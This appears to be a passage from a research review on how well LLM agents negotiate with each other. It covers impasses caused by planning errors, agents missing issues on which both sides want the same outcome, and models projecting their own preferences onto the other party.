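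A planning error is a more likely cause of these impasses than fixed-pie thinking or hard bargaining. In fixed-pie thinking, which is common among human negotiators, people mistakenly assume that any gain for the other side must come at their own expense. These agents' written reasoning mostly identified the other side's preferences correctly, and the sellers were too soft to fit hard bargaining. In one exchange, the two sides made offers that each made sense alone but worked against each other. The buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance on its old car, and the seller replied by adding accessories and asking to return the allowance to $5,000.

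Agreeableness learned in post-training could also explain the soft sellers, as could the prompt, which told both sides that making a deal was important. The experiment cannot separate these explanations from poor planning. Roles also mattered, since Qwen's buyers held back on what they thought the seller wanted while DeepSeek's buyers gave way on it.

Every failure in this experiment was probably an impasse. Each side's limit was the worst contract within its own permitted ranges, and the two sides' ranges overlapped on every term, so a deal better than walking away was available. Knowing the other side's preferences had no clear effect on how often talks failed. Qwen's failure rate was 22% with informed sellers and 13% when neither side had a summary. The rate without summaries was 5% in another experiment with the same set-up, so the difference may be due to chance. For DeepSeek, informing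 the seller made almost no difference.

### Shared interests that agents miss

A test for fixed-pie thinking needs an issue on which both sides want the same thing without knowing that they agree. In *Social perception in negotiation*, Thompson and Hastie (1990) found that many people fail to notice such issues and settle for worse agreements than they could have had. In *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, Thompson and Hrebec (1996) reviewed 32 experiments and found that such agreements are pervasive.

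In the preprint *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the equivalent test with models from two families. In 160 negotiations over a job or a supply contract, the two sides bargained over five issues, one of which had the same best outcome for both. They reached a deal 96.2% of the time but missed the shared best outcome in 76.6% of deals. A random choice among the packages that both sides would accept would have missed it about as often. Two agents who each insisted on their own favourite outcome for that issue would have agreed on it immediately, so in the deals that missed it, at least one agent must have given up something the other side also wanted.

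People seem to miss shared interests partly because they are involved in the negotiation. *They saw a negotiation* found that neutral observers were more likely than the negotiators to notice compatible interests, and that high involvement made partisan observers less accurate. Li and colleagues gave a model the transcripts and asked it to identify the shared issue, either as one of the negotiators or as an outside analyst. It succeeded 36.9% of the time as a negotiator and 35.0% as an analyst, which suggests that it was limited by what it could infer rather than by taking part. But the analyst had a stake of its own, so it was less neutral than the human observers, and one model answered all the questions.

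The errors were also systematic. When Li and colleagues changed only the model's own payoffs, it correctly named the partner's top priority 66.6% of the time if its payoffs matched the partner's, but 51.6% of the time if they were reversed. The model partly filled gaps in the evidence with its own preferences. That could produce something like fixed-pie thinking, because an agent that assumes the other side has the same priorities will see fewer trades that suit both.

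These errors reduced the value of the agents' deals without preventing agreement. The average deal in Li and colleagues' experiment left 20.5% of the available joint value unclaimed. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) also reports that its models agreed easily, but in only 21.2% of 160 tasks did even the best, a Claude model, reach a deal that could not be improved for one side without hurting the other. Delay can also reduce a deal's value without preventing it, so Liang and Xu measured that loss separately from the agreement rate.

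Agents that misjudge what the other side wants need a different remedy from agents that judge it correctly but don't act on it. An experimenter could distinguish the two problems by telling both agents, before the talks, which issue they agree on. If they then settled that issue at once, they had lacked the information. If they still traded it away, they would be repeating the mistake of the car sellers, who knew what the other side wanted but gained nothing from knowing it.
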